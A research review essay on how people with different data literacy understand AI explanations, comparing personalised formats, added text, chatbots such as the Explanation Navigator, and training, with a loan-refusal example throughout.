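*How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* suggests that one kind of picture, the icon array, takes more effort to read than numbers. In the study, 665 people answered questions about six imaginary drugs, and some people had only 15 to 30 seconds per question. The time limit reduced people's knowledge more when they had icon arrays than when they had numbers. Graph literacy made no difference to the effect of the time limit.

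The same experiment suggests keeping to one format for each reader. People made worse choices when three drugs were shown as numbers and three as icon arrays, and they favoured the ones shown as icon arrays. A bank that explained one loan offer in text and another in a chart could unintentionally bias an applicant's choice.

### Personalised explanations of AI

Researchers studying AI explanations have mostly looked at users' personality and experience rather than their ability to read charts. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked whether such characteristics matter enough to justify personalising explanations. They had 149 people check the work of a model that flags offensive online comments. For each comment, the system highlighted the ten words LIME ranked as most important and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants spent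 20 minutes on the task, rated their understanding and then took a 12-question test worth up to 15 points.

Nimmo and colleagues recorded age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted test scores. Someone 20 years older scored about 1.1 to 1.3 points lower, and someone one point higher in openness on a seven-point scale scored about half a point lower. The researchers suspect that the odd result for openness comes from their very short personality questionnaire. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. People's ratings of their own understanding were almost uncorrelated with their scores (a correlation of 0.01).

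Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and they question whether personalising explanations is worth the effort. They also object that few people will fill in a long questionnaire before using a system once, and that nobody knows what design would help older users.

The practical objections are stronger than the statistical one. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the study could show who understood it but not whether different people needed different ones. Groups with similar overall results can still need different formats. In the painkiller experiment, the two graph literacy groups differed by only about two percentage points when averaged over both formats, yet each did better with a different format. Nimmo and colleagues also didn't measure graph reading, which they suggest future research should examine. And 95% of participants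 rated their AI experience between 1 and 4 on a scale up to 10, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) studied explanations in a tutoring system that teaches an algorithm and gives hints when it predicts that a student is learning little. One group of students could open up to six pages of text and diagrams about why they had received a hint and how the system had chosen it. The researchers compared 24 students who opened these pages with 17 who used a version without them.

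Explanations made students trust the hints more and find them more helpful, but did not significantly improve learning overall. Conati and colleagues then checked whether the effects depended on any of 11 student characteristics. The one closest to literacy was reading proficiency, measured with an English vocabulary test. Explanations made the hints less confusing for good readers but more confusing for weaker ones. The researchers suggest giving weaker readers less text and more graphics, or discouraging them from opening the explanations.

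This pattern would support matching explanations to readers, because the best choice differed between groups. But the result is based on how confusing 41 students said the hints were, not on what they learned. With 11 characteristics and nine ratings, there were 99 possible interactions, and at least one would have a p-value this low (0.0016) by chance roughly 15% of the time. The comparison also left out six students who had access to explanations but never opened them, so the groups were no longer fully random.

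Less conscientious (less organised and diligent) students tended to learn more with explanations than without them, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. The evidence is weaker still (p = 0.035, from 11 tests).

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) built on this work in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They recruited students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message urged them to keep reading if they closed it too soon. The other 16 had to click a button to see the explanation.

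Students who got the automatic version looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds in the other group. They made 70% of the possible improvement between a test before the session and one after it, while the others made 20%. They also tended to rate the explanations as more distracting and confusing, though the difference was not significant. A designer who relied only on those ratings might have dropped the version students learned more from.

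This is encouraging evidence that how a system delivers explanations matters, but it isn't evidence for matching them to readers' data literacy. Bahel and colleagues targeted motivation and didn't change the explanations' content. They tested only the students they were targeting, so the automatic version might have helped everyone. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change, and another trial would need to confirm it.

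Studies of people's preferences give some support for matching. Bahel and colleagues cite research on a system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations than clinicians did. In another study they cite, people who knew less about music preferred song recommendations explained in a sentence, without graphs. Neither result shows that people understood their preferred version better.

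A system may fail to produce a suitable explanation even when it has information about its reader. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a language model that adapts explanations of task plans for AI experts, subject experts or non-experts. Independent evaluators who guessed the intended reader of each explanation were right 49.8% of the time for a construction task and 62.4% for an agricultural one. For construction explanations meant for non-experts, they were right only 36.7% of the time, close to the one in three expected from random guessing. The explanations often stayed highly technical regardless of the intended reader.

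### Estimating literacy without a long test

A bank is unlikely to give every applicant a ten-minute graph literacy test, and asking applicants to rate their own graph literacy is a poor way to sort them. In *Tell Me Without Telling Me*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 235 people the Mini-VLAT test and the Subjective Graph Literacy scale, on which people rate themselves. They put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to them. On that curve, people who scored 0.36 on the test rated themselves at 0.78 on average, while people who scored 0.67 rated themselves at 0.75.

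Chang and colleagues instead infer literacy from where people look. Participants saw blurred versions of the charts and clicked to reveal small circles of detail, so the researchers could map each person's attention. High scorers on Mini-VLAT and CALVI concentrated on the same few places and paid more attention to titles, axis labels and legends. Low scorers' attention was more scattered and differed more from person to person.

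The researchers trained a model to predict from these maps whether someone was in the upper or lower half on each test. Using a single chart, it was right 86% of the time on average. It did best on CALVI (93%) and self-ratings (90%). It did worst (73%) on Mini-VLAT, which tests basic chart reading, the ability a bank would most want to know about before deciding whether to send a chart.

The evaluation used only 20 people, so the true figure for Mini-VLAT could be between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and about 90%. Chang and colleagues also picked the most informative of 27 charts by its accuracy, which may make the method look better than it is. Clicking on a blurred chart is slower and more deliberate than ordinary looking. The researchers also found that people who attended to the same regions sometimes gave different answers, and they present the method as a supplement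 to tests. A bank using it would need an applicant to look at a chart before it could decide whether to include one in her explanation.

Misjudging readers quickly uses up the gain from matching. The painkiller results allow a rough estimate. Readers who got the right format for their group averaged 76.8% and readers who got the wrong one averaged 68.5%, so if a share p of readers get the right one:

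average score = 68.5 + 8.3p

For the two graph literacy scales, p follows from the reliabilities given earlier (0.79 and 0.33), assuming that ability and test scores both follow bell curves and that the designer splits readers at the median.

| Way of sorting readers | Share sorted correctly | Average score | Gain over numbers for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 76.8% | 3.5 |
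| Full Graph Literacy Scale | 85% | 75.6% | 2.3 |
| Attention to one chart | 73% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| Short Graph Literacy Scale | 69% | 74.3% | 1.0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 72.7% | −0.6 |

Below about 57%, matching would be worse than giving everyone numbers. The estimate probably understates what perfect sorting could achieve, because it assumes the experiment grouped students correctly. But it also assumes that the advantage of graphs for literate readers is as large as measured, which is uncertain.

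### Language models as stand-in readers

Instead of testing real users, a designer could ask a language model to play readers with different levels of literacy, then check which version of an explanation each simulated reader understands. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) tried this with Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the 53 questions in VLAT. The prompt for the low-literacy reader described someone who rarely sees charts, struggles with anything beyond simple bar charts and sometimes picks an answer because part of the chart stands out. Panda based this reader on people who got no more than 27 questions right, about half the test.

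| Simulated reader | Correct with chart images | Correct with text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 75% | 98% |
| Medium literacy | 73% | 97% |
| High literacy | 75% | 97% |
| No role assigned | 69% | 97% |

Real people averaged about 65%. When told to play someone who couldn't read charts, the model read them slightly better than it did with no role. The roles also made the model less like human readers in which questions were hard for it. With images, the correlation between question difficulty for people and for the model was 0.44 when the model had no role and 0.31 when it played the low-literacy reader.

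A designer who used these simulated readers would conclude that nearly any chart suits everyone. Panda tested only one model, and others might follow the role more closely. But simulated readers would need to make the mistakes that real people make, not just more mistakes. Panda points out that people who can't read a bar chart seldom write about it, so a model has few examples to learn from. It may rely on stereotypes, such as treating low visualization literacy as a sign of little education, although the two are only weakly related. Panda recommends using simulated readers for early comparisons of designs, but not for final evaluations.

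### One version for everyone or several

The evidence so far favours finding one clear version and giving it to everyone. The text summary worked as well as the alternatives for blood pressure, as did the text block for survival rates, and Collaris and colleagues' comparison of SHAP charts favoured bar charts regardless of people's self-rated skills. Using a single version also avoids misjudging anyone's data literacy. Applicants can compare their explanations with one another, and a debt adviser has only one format to learn.

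But a simpler version may contain less information. A sentence can include all the numbers from a bar chart, while a traffic light leaves them out. Applicants who scored 49 and 31 would both see red, although the first missed the pass mark of 50 by one point and might succeed if she applied again soon. Shaffer and colleagues mention earlier research in which patients found traffic lights too simple and preferred graphics that seemed more informative. Simple explanations can also mislead. In Xuan and colleagues' study, participants drew unsupported conclusions from the explanations they found easiest.

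Removing content is harder to justify when only some people lose it. If a bank sorted 1,000 applicants by literacy with 73% accuracy, about 135 of the 500 more literate ones would get the reduced version, probably without knowing that a fuller one existed. Even perfect sorting would be troubling, because literacy scores tend to be lower among people with less schooling and people who take the test in a second language. These applicants would get fewer reasons for the same refusal, and so have less to go on if they wanted to challenge a mistake in the bank's data. Conati and colleagues suggest discouraging weaker readers from opening explanations, which has the same drawback, though less is at stake with a study hint than with a loan. Chang and colleagues warn that charts that adapt to the viewer could reduce people's control over how they interpret data. They propose a milder kind of adaptation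 that removes nothing, such as highlighting the axes for someone who seems lost.

One argument for tiered explanations is that a detailed chart doesn't inform someone who can't read it. Sending every applicant the same waterfall plot treats them equally in a formal sense but leaves some with nothing they can use. People with different jobs to do also have good reason to get different information. A bank's auditor needs to know how the model treats thousands of customers, while an applicant needs to know about her own case. Nimmo and colleagues recommend working out what broad groups like these need before trying to personalise explanations for individuals.

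One compromise is to show everyone a simple version first and let them go on to the details. The bank then doesn't have to judge anyone's literacy, but people may not look any further. In Conati and colleagues' study, six of the 30 students with access to explanations never opened them, and none of the others reached the most detailed page. In Bahel and colleagues' trial, nine of the 16 students who had to click a button never did, and three of those nine hadn't noticed it. When the first page opened by itself, 14 of 20 students went on to read more. Similarly, a bank could put a plain sentence at the top of every refusal letter and the full chart directly below it.

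## Adding text, dialogue or training

A bank can keep its chart and help the applicant read it by printing a commentary beside it, giving her a chatbot to question, or teaching her in advance how such charts work. Unlike choosing a different format for each reader, these methods don't take any information away from her.

### Written text beside the chart

Some people would welcome text. One of the legal experts who struggled with SHAP charts told State and colleagues, "I usually understand more written text better than plots and schedules."

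In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested whether adding text to explanation charts helps. They took seven charts from earlier research, including a LIME chart of heart attack risk, a ranking of the factors in credit risk and a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, an image of each chart and some background on the AI behind it. The model wrote a six-part commentary covering what the AI does, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice.

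The 128 participants saw every chart twice, once with the commentary and once without. Half of them saw the plain charts first. Each time, they rated their understanding of how the model works and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

With the text, average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, or by 0.26 before rounding. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts. The gains ranged from 0.19 points for a biography with highlighted words, which people already found easy, to 0.53 for the circuit board. In an earlier run with 63 other people and text written by an older model, GPT-4o, perceived understanding rose by 0.43 and trust by 0.30.

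Individual results varied a lot around these averages. Perceived understanding rose for 55% of the 128 participants, stayed the same for 19% and fell for 26%. The median gain was only 0.14 points, equivalent to rating one of the seven charts one point higher.

The gain in trust is less certain than the gain in perceived understanding. Everyone saw each chart twice, so participants could easily have guessed that the researchers expected the text to help. Ratings from the first half of the session avoid this problem, since each person had seen only one version by then. In that half, perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher among people who had the text. Trust was only 0.10 points higher, which could be due to chance (p = 0.40). However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 0.26.

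Reading times raise another doubt. The commentary on the circuit board has about 200 words, which would take roughly 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Participants spent a median of 14.8 seconds on that page, including time to give their ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds on the page without text. Yet text raised perceived understanding most for this chart. Skimming might be enough to learn what the yellow patch means, but some people may have felt better informed just because an explanation was there, as with placebo explanations. The 63 people in the earlier run seem to have read more, since their median time per chart rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds with text.

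Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three attention checks, but this is probably less serious than it sounds. Most of the failures came from a question about whether 2010 came after 1990, which 41 people got wrong, and Truss and colleagues could not rule out a mistake in its answer key. The 75 who passed all three checks had slightly larger gains than the full sample.

### Who gained most from the text

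People who seldom used explanation tools gained more. For each step up the frequency-of-use scale, the gain was 0.16 points smaller for perceived understanding and 0.13 points smaller for trust. This may be because text helps people who are less able to read charts, but other explanations are possible.

Less experienced users may have had more room to improve. Frequent users of explanation tools gave higher ratings overall, and someone who rates her understanding at 4.5 out of 5 can gain at most half a point. Frequent users may also have been overconfident about the plain charts, as Truss and colleagues suggest.

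By contrast, people who used AI more often in everyday life and people with more education gained more trust from the text. Neither group gained significantly more perceived understanding after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Even these results are less certain than they look, because the main analysis assumes that text helped everyone equally. Without that assumption, the standard errors of the average gains were about 60% larger. If the standard errors of the differences between groups grew as much, the result would still be significant for explanation tools, but borderline for everyday AI use and not significant for education.

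None of these measures tests literacy. Participants reported how often they used explanation tools, and 59% said at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for people recruited online, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

The experiment also did not test objective understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text could have helped people understand the charts or only made them think they did. Almost all the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding, which fits both possibilities.

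### Other evidence on text

Other studies of text also rely on ratings. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025), over 100 people rated a SHAP waterfall plot and then a chatbot's written explanation. They preferred the text regardless of how much they knew about machine learning. But everyone saw the plot first, so they had a chance to make sense of the prediction before reading the text.

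Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, tested software that gives ChatGPT information about what each feature means, what the model is for and what kind of reader the explanation is for. They showed explanations of a liver disease model to five laypeople and two doctors. Laypeople's average rating, out of 5, rose from 1.55 for SHAP charts alone to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text that used this information. The doctors' ratings were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. With only seven participants, this is weak evidence that text matters more to readers who don't know the subject.

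Experts may also want text, but less of it. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), engineers evaluating written explanations of an AI's recommendations for industrial machinery skipped the breakdown of each factor and looked for the recommendation. They preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and one reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section explaining the SHAP values. The researchers removed the raw values and put a one-sentence summary first. A bank's refusal letter could also start with a one-sentence summary and keep the raw values in the chart.

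Some evidence suggests that written explanations can improve performance. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations made radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. The comparison group had no help from a language model, so the study doesn't show whether text helps people read a chart.

### Chatbots that correct misreadings

A chatbot can answer questions that the writer of a commentary didn't expect, but Xuan and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to correct mistakes people had already made. They interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about three explanations of a credit decision. All nine tried to use the slope or shape of what-if curves to judge which input mattered most, but the curves don't show this.

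The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard, so that participants had the information to answer every question. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they liked best and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had ranked the inputs from the what-if curves. When the feature importance chart seemed to show the same ranking, the participant took this as proof that the curves had been the right explanation to use.

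A simple chatbot didn't reliably help either. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but never said why the first explanation couldn't answer that question. One participant read about feature importance and still insisted on using the what-if curves to rank the inputs.

The Explanation Navigator, which Xuan and colleagues built in response, adds this missing step. When a user asks a question about the explanation on the screen, the system does the following:

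1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks a prepared description of the explanation to see whether that explanation can provide the answer.
3. If not, it tells the user why not.
4. It shows an explanation that can provide the answer.

Suppose the refused loan applicant looks at her feature importance chart and asks whether fewer loans would raise her score. The Navigator would tell her that the bar shows only how her current number of loans affected her score, then show her a what-if curve for loans. A language model interprets her question and words the reply, but ordinary software calculates the values and draws the charts, so the language model has less opportunity to make up numbers.

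### Testing the Explanation Navigator

The experiment had 316 participants, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Each person saw either feature importance charts or what-if curves. The researchers also assigned them to one of three conditions, which made six groups of 51 to 54 people:

- The first condition had only the explanation, with a short note on what it conveys.
- The second added a chatbot that stated the explanation's scope (what it can and can't show) but did not offer another explanation.
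- The third had the full Navigator.

People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with the chatbot switched off. The explanation contained the answers to four, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Condition | Feature importance: stated information | Feature importance: information left open | What-if curves: information left open |
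|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the scope | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator also improved accuracy on information stated in the what-if curves, by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone. It was not significantly better on this information than the chatbot that only gave the scope. This makes sense because the two systems worked the same way when the on-screen explanation contained the answer.

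People who had used the Navigator did better both on open questions, where the right answer was "cannot tell", and on the other questions, so they must have learned something about which questions each explanation can answer. Greater caution alone wouldn't explain the improvement, because someone who always chose "cannot tell" would get every open question right and every other question wrong.

On open questions, stating the scope accounted for more than half of the Navigator's benefit with feature importance charts (21.0 of 37.0 points) but less than half with what-if curves (17.9 of 44.2 points). Xuan and colleagues suggest that a second explanation helps because the contrast makes the limits of the first one clearer.

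Ratings alone would have revealed almost none of this. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. Among people shown feature importance charts, those the chatbot had told about the scope understood the charts better but rated them as less detailed. A bank that relied on customer ratings might have removed the chatbot's most useful feature.

Some of the improvement may come from extra time. People spent an average of 6.4 minutes talking to one chatbot and 7.4 minutes talking to the other, while people without a chatbot had no comparable task. The one-minute gap can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbots.

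The Navigator experiment can't show whether the conversation itself mattered or whether a printed sentence about the chart's limits would have worked as well, because no group received one without a chatbot. A bank could print "This chart does not show what would happen if you had fewer loans" under every chart at almost no cost. The circuit board commentary in Truss and colleagues' study includes a similar sentence, which says that the heatmap shows where the model detected a problem but not why it occurred.

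The argument for dialogue is that a chart leaves so many questions open that few people would read a full list of them, but a chatbot can mention just the limit that matters to the person asking. Users would often run into such limits, since the explanation participants were shown couldn't answer 77.5% of their questions.

The test came straight after practice and used the same kinds of explanation and similar questions, so it doesn't show whether people would remember the lesson a month later or apply it to another chart. The researchers also didn't measure graph literacy, although Xuan and colleagues had in their earlier experiment with 200 people. Without that measure, it's unclear whether the Navigator mostly helped weak chart readers or people who already knew what to ask.

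### Conversations with and without a well-trained chatbot

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived and objective understanding before and after a conversation. The 60 participants came from a range of academic subjects and had never been involved in research on explainable AI. Twenty talked to LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also interpret images, and 20 talked to a version the researchers had trained further on simulated conversations about explanations. The other 20 spent 15 minutes studying the explanations alone.

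The explanations showed which parts of a photograph a model had used to identify what was in it. In the test, three models gave the same answers for five photographs but had different explanations. Participants had to use the explanations to choose the model that would be most accurate on new photographs. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Within each group, five people saw each of four explanation methods. The table averages the results over the four methods. Perceived understanding is on a scale from 1 to 7.

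| Group | Correct choices, before → after | Perceived understanding, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Studied alone | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 |
| Further-trained version | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 |

Fifteen more minutes with the explanations barely helped, which suggests that people need more than time. The further-trained chatbot produced the largest gains in both perceived understanding and correct choices. The original LLaVA-1.5's gains were about 60% as large for perceived understanding but only about 40% as large for correct choices. These proportions are rough because each group had 20 people, but they suggest that a weaker chatbot can make people feel much better informed without teaching them much.

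One weakness of the test is that participants could do well by picking the explanation that looked most sensible, because Zhang and colleagues chose photographs for which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. That strategy would fail with the biased loan model described earlier, where the most sensible-looking explanation was false.

Participants asked 358 questions, and about a quarter concerned basic ideas such as what a deep learning model is. A chart designer is unlikely to include that information, and people who already know it wouldn't want to read it. This is a good reason to offer a chatbot to readers whose knowledge varies widely.

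### Teaching people before they see a chart

The Navigator experiment is also the best evidence on training, because the chatbot was off during the test and participants had to rely on what they had learned from it. In effect, they had taken a short lesson on reading one kind of explanation.

Lessons can also help people read unfamiliar charts, at least in schools. Boucher, Kejstova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Data Visualization Literacy*, taught 68 middle and high school students with a textbook, a comic, a video or a game. The lessons covered line charts, area charts, stacked area charts and streamgraphs, in which coloured bands flow around a central line and vary in thickness. In tests before and after the lessons, students improved significantly on stacked area charts and streamgraphs, with no significant difference between the four materials.

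With an average of 17 students per material, the study could detect only very large differences between materials, of around one standard deviation, so it doesn't establish that they are equally good. Some of the improvement may also come from taking the test a second time.

The students mostly learned to read charts at a basic level. More than 70% could pick out simpler information but struggled to identify patterns or relationships. With all four materials, some students got tired of reading and skimmed or misread important points. Adults given a long guide to a SHAP chart may well do the same.

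Boucher and colleagues did not use AI explanations, but a force plot is at least as unfamiliar to most people as a streamgraph. A similar lesson might teach an applicant to read the bars. It wouldn't necessarily teach her that a bar doesn't show the effect of changing a feature, because that depends on how SHAP works rather than how to read a chart.

Practice without instruction isn't always enough. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants did no better than guessing even after practising with feedback on fully correct explanations.

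People can find a tutorial useful without learning much about the model it is meant to explain. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes tutorials based on a model that distinguishes deceptive from genuine writing. Participants found the training useful but couldn't see why particular words counted as signs of deception. One English graduate said it had helped them think about the nuances of language, which may be a real benefit.

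General lessons about AI can raise people's opinion of their own knowledge. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a trial with 274 Americans, about half of whom played the role of a language model in training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Their ratings also rose on an item about data literacy. The trial tested whether training affects how AI persuades people, not whether they could read an explanation. A higher self-rating is also weak evidence of learning, given the overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues found.

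Other training research examines whether people rely on AI appropriately, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Examples are *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) and *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which uses debugging as the training. Reliance matters in practice, but a person can learn to distrust a model in certain situations without learning to read its explanations.

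### Ranking the evidence

Of the three kinds of help, adding text has the strongest evidence that it improves ratings and the weakest that it improves understanding. The table ranks text, dialogue and training by the quality of the evidence that they work, not by the size of their effects.

| Help | Evidence on ratings | Evidence on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Text | First: similar gains in two samples, and the gain in perceived understanding also appears when each person has seen only one version | Third: no test of what people learned from text beside a chart |
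| Dialogue | Second: large gains among 60 people, but no significant change in ease of understanding among 316 | First: better quiz scores among 316 people and better choices of model among 60 |
| Training | Third: higher self-rated AI literacy and favourable comments, but no ratings of explanation charts | Second: better scores among 68 students, but on ordinary charts |

The ranking for understanding depends on counting the Navigator as dialogue. If a printed statement of scope worked as well as a chatbot, text would rank higher. The difference between dialogue and text may therefore reflect what researchers have tested more than which is better. A trial could settle this by giving one group the Navigator's main points in print and another the Navigator itself, then giving both the same quiz.

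### Errors that the reader can't catch

Adding text or dialogue carries a risk because the readers most likely to depend on it are those who can't read the chart, and they can't use the chart to check the commentary or the chatbot's answers.

While developing their software, Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the two main numbers on a SHAP waterfall plot, the average prediction and the prediction for the person in question. In the earlier SHAP example, the average score was 0.30, the applicant scored 0.40 and the pass mark was 0.50. If ChatGPT swapped the first two numbers in its commentary, she would think she was below average and 0.20 short of the pass mark, when she was above average and only 0.10 short. Anyone who can read a waterfall plot could spot the mistake.

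The researchers reduced this risk by defining both numbers in the instructions to ChatGPT and supplying the contributions as both a table and a picture. Another risk is that the text adds information that isn't in the chart. In their finished example, a patient's high level of an enzyme called GGT raised the predicted risk of liver disease by 0.20. ChatGPT added that the level was "possibly due to alcohol use". This is medically reasonable, but the chart doesn't show what caused the high level. A patient who doesn't drink might conclude that the model had wrongly labelled them a drinker.

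Chatbots have more chances to make mistakes because nobody can check their answers in advance. Three annotators judged a sample of replies from Zhang and colleagues' better chatbot and rated 80% to 87% as factually correct, depending on the type of question. Each participant asked roughly nine questions, so at that rate a typical conversation would include one or two wrong answers. Current language models are much better than LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, but a bank with a million customers would still have to plan for some errors.

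Experiments may also make text look safer than it would be in everyday use. Truss and colleagues compared six language models, chose the one with the lowest error rate and checked its seven commentaries against explanations by experts. A bank that generates a new commentary for every customer couldn't check each one that carefully.

But people also make many mistakes without help. In the Navigator experiment, people with only a feature importance chart wrongly answered about a third of the questions on stated information and most of the open questions. A commentary with occasional errors could still leave the average reader better informed. However, someone given a clear but false commentary has no reason to ask for help, as someone baffled by a chart might. A systematic fault, such as swapping two numbers, could also mislead thousands of customers in the same way.

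Fluent text can also hide that an explanation may be plausible but not faithful. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a man who asks a travel chatbot why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those details influenced the recommendation or the chatbot put the reason together afterwards.

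Some researchers accept part of this trade-off. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts and proposed systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense instead of how the algorithm produced it. Where appropriate, these systems would prioritize plausibility in context over full algorithmic detail. A nurse deciding whether to change a dose may need the medical reasoning more than a list of SHAP values. But an applicant refused by a bank may want to know whether it treated her unfairly, and a sensible reason that didn't drive the decision would hide the answer.

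Training has an advantage here because it gives people a way to check the text. But people don't always catch the errors they are able to catch. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task without help, had information showing that the system was very unsure, and had the expertise to understand it. Spillner and colleagues found that others may barely read the explanation.

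None of the experiments on text or dialogue planted errors to see who noticed, although Truss and colleagues recommend error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. Researchers could test people's graph literacy and then show each person a SHAP chart with a commentary. Half of the commentaries would swap the average and the applicant's score. If people with low graph literacy rated both versions as equally clear and repeated the wrong score, a bank would have good reason to fill in the numbers with software and use the language model only for the wording around them.
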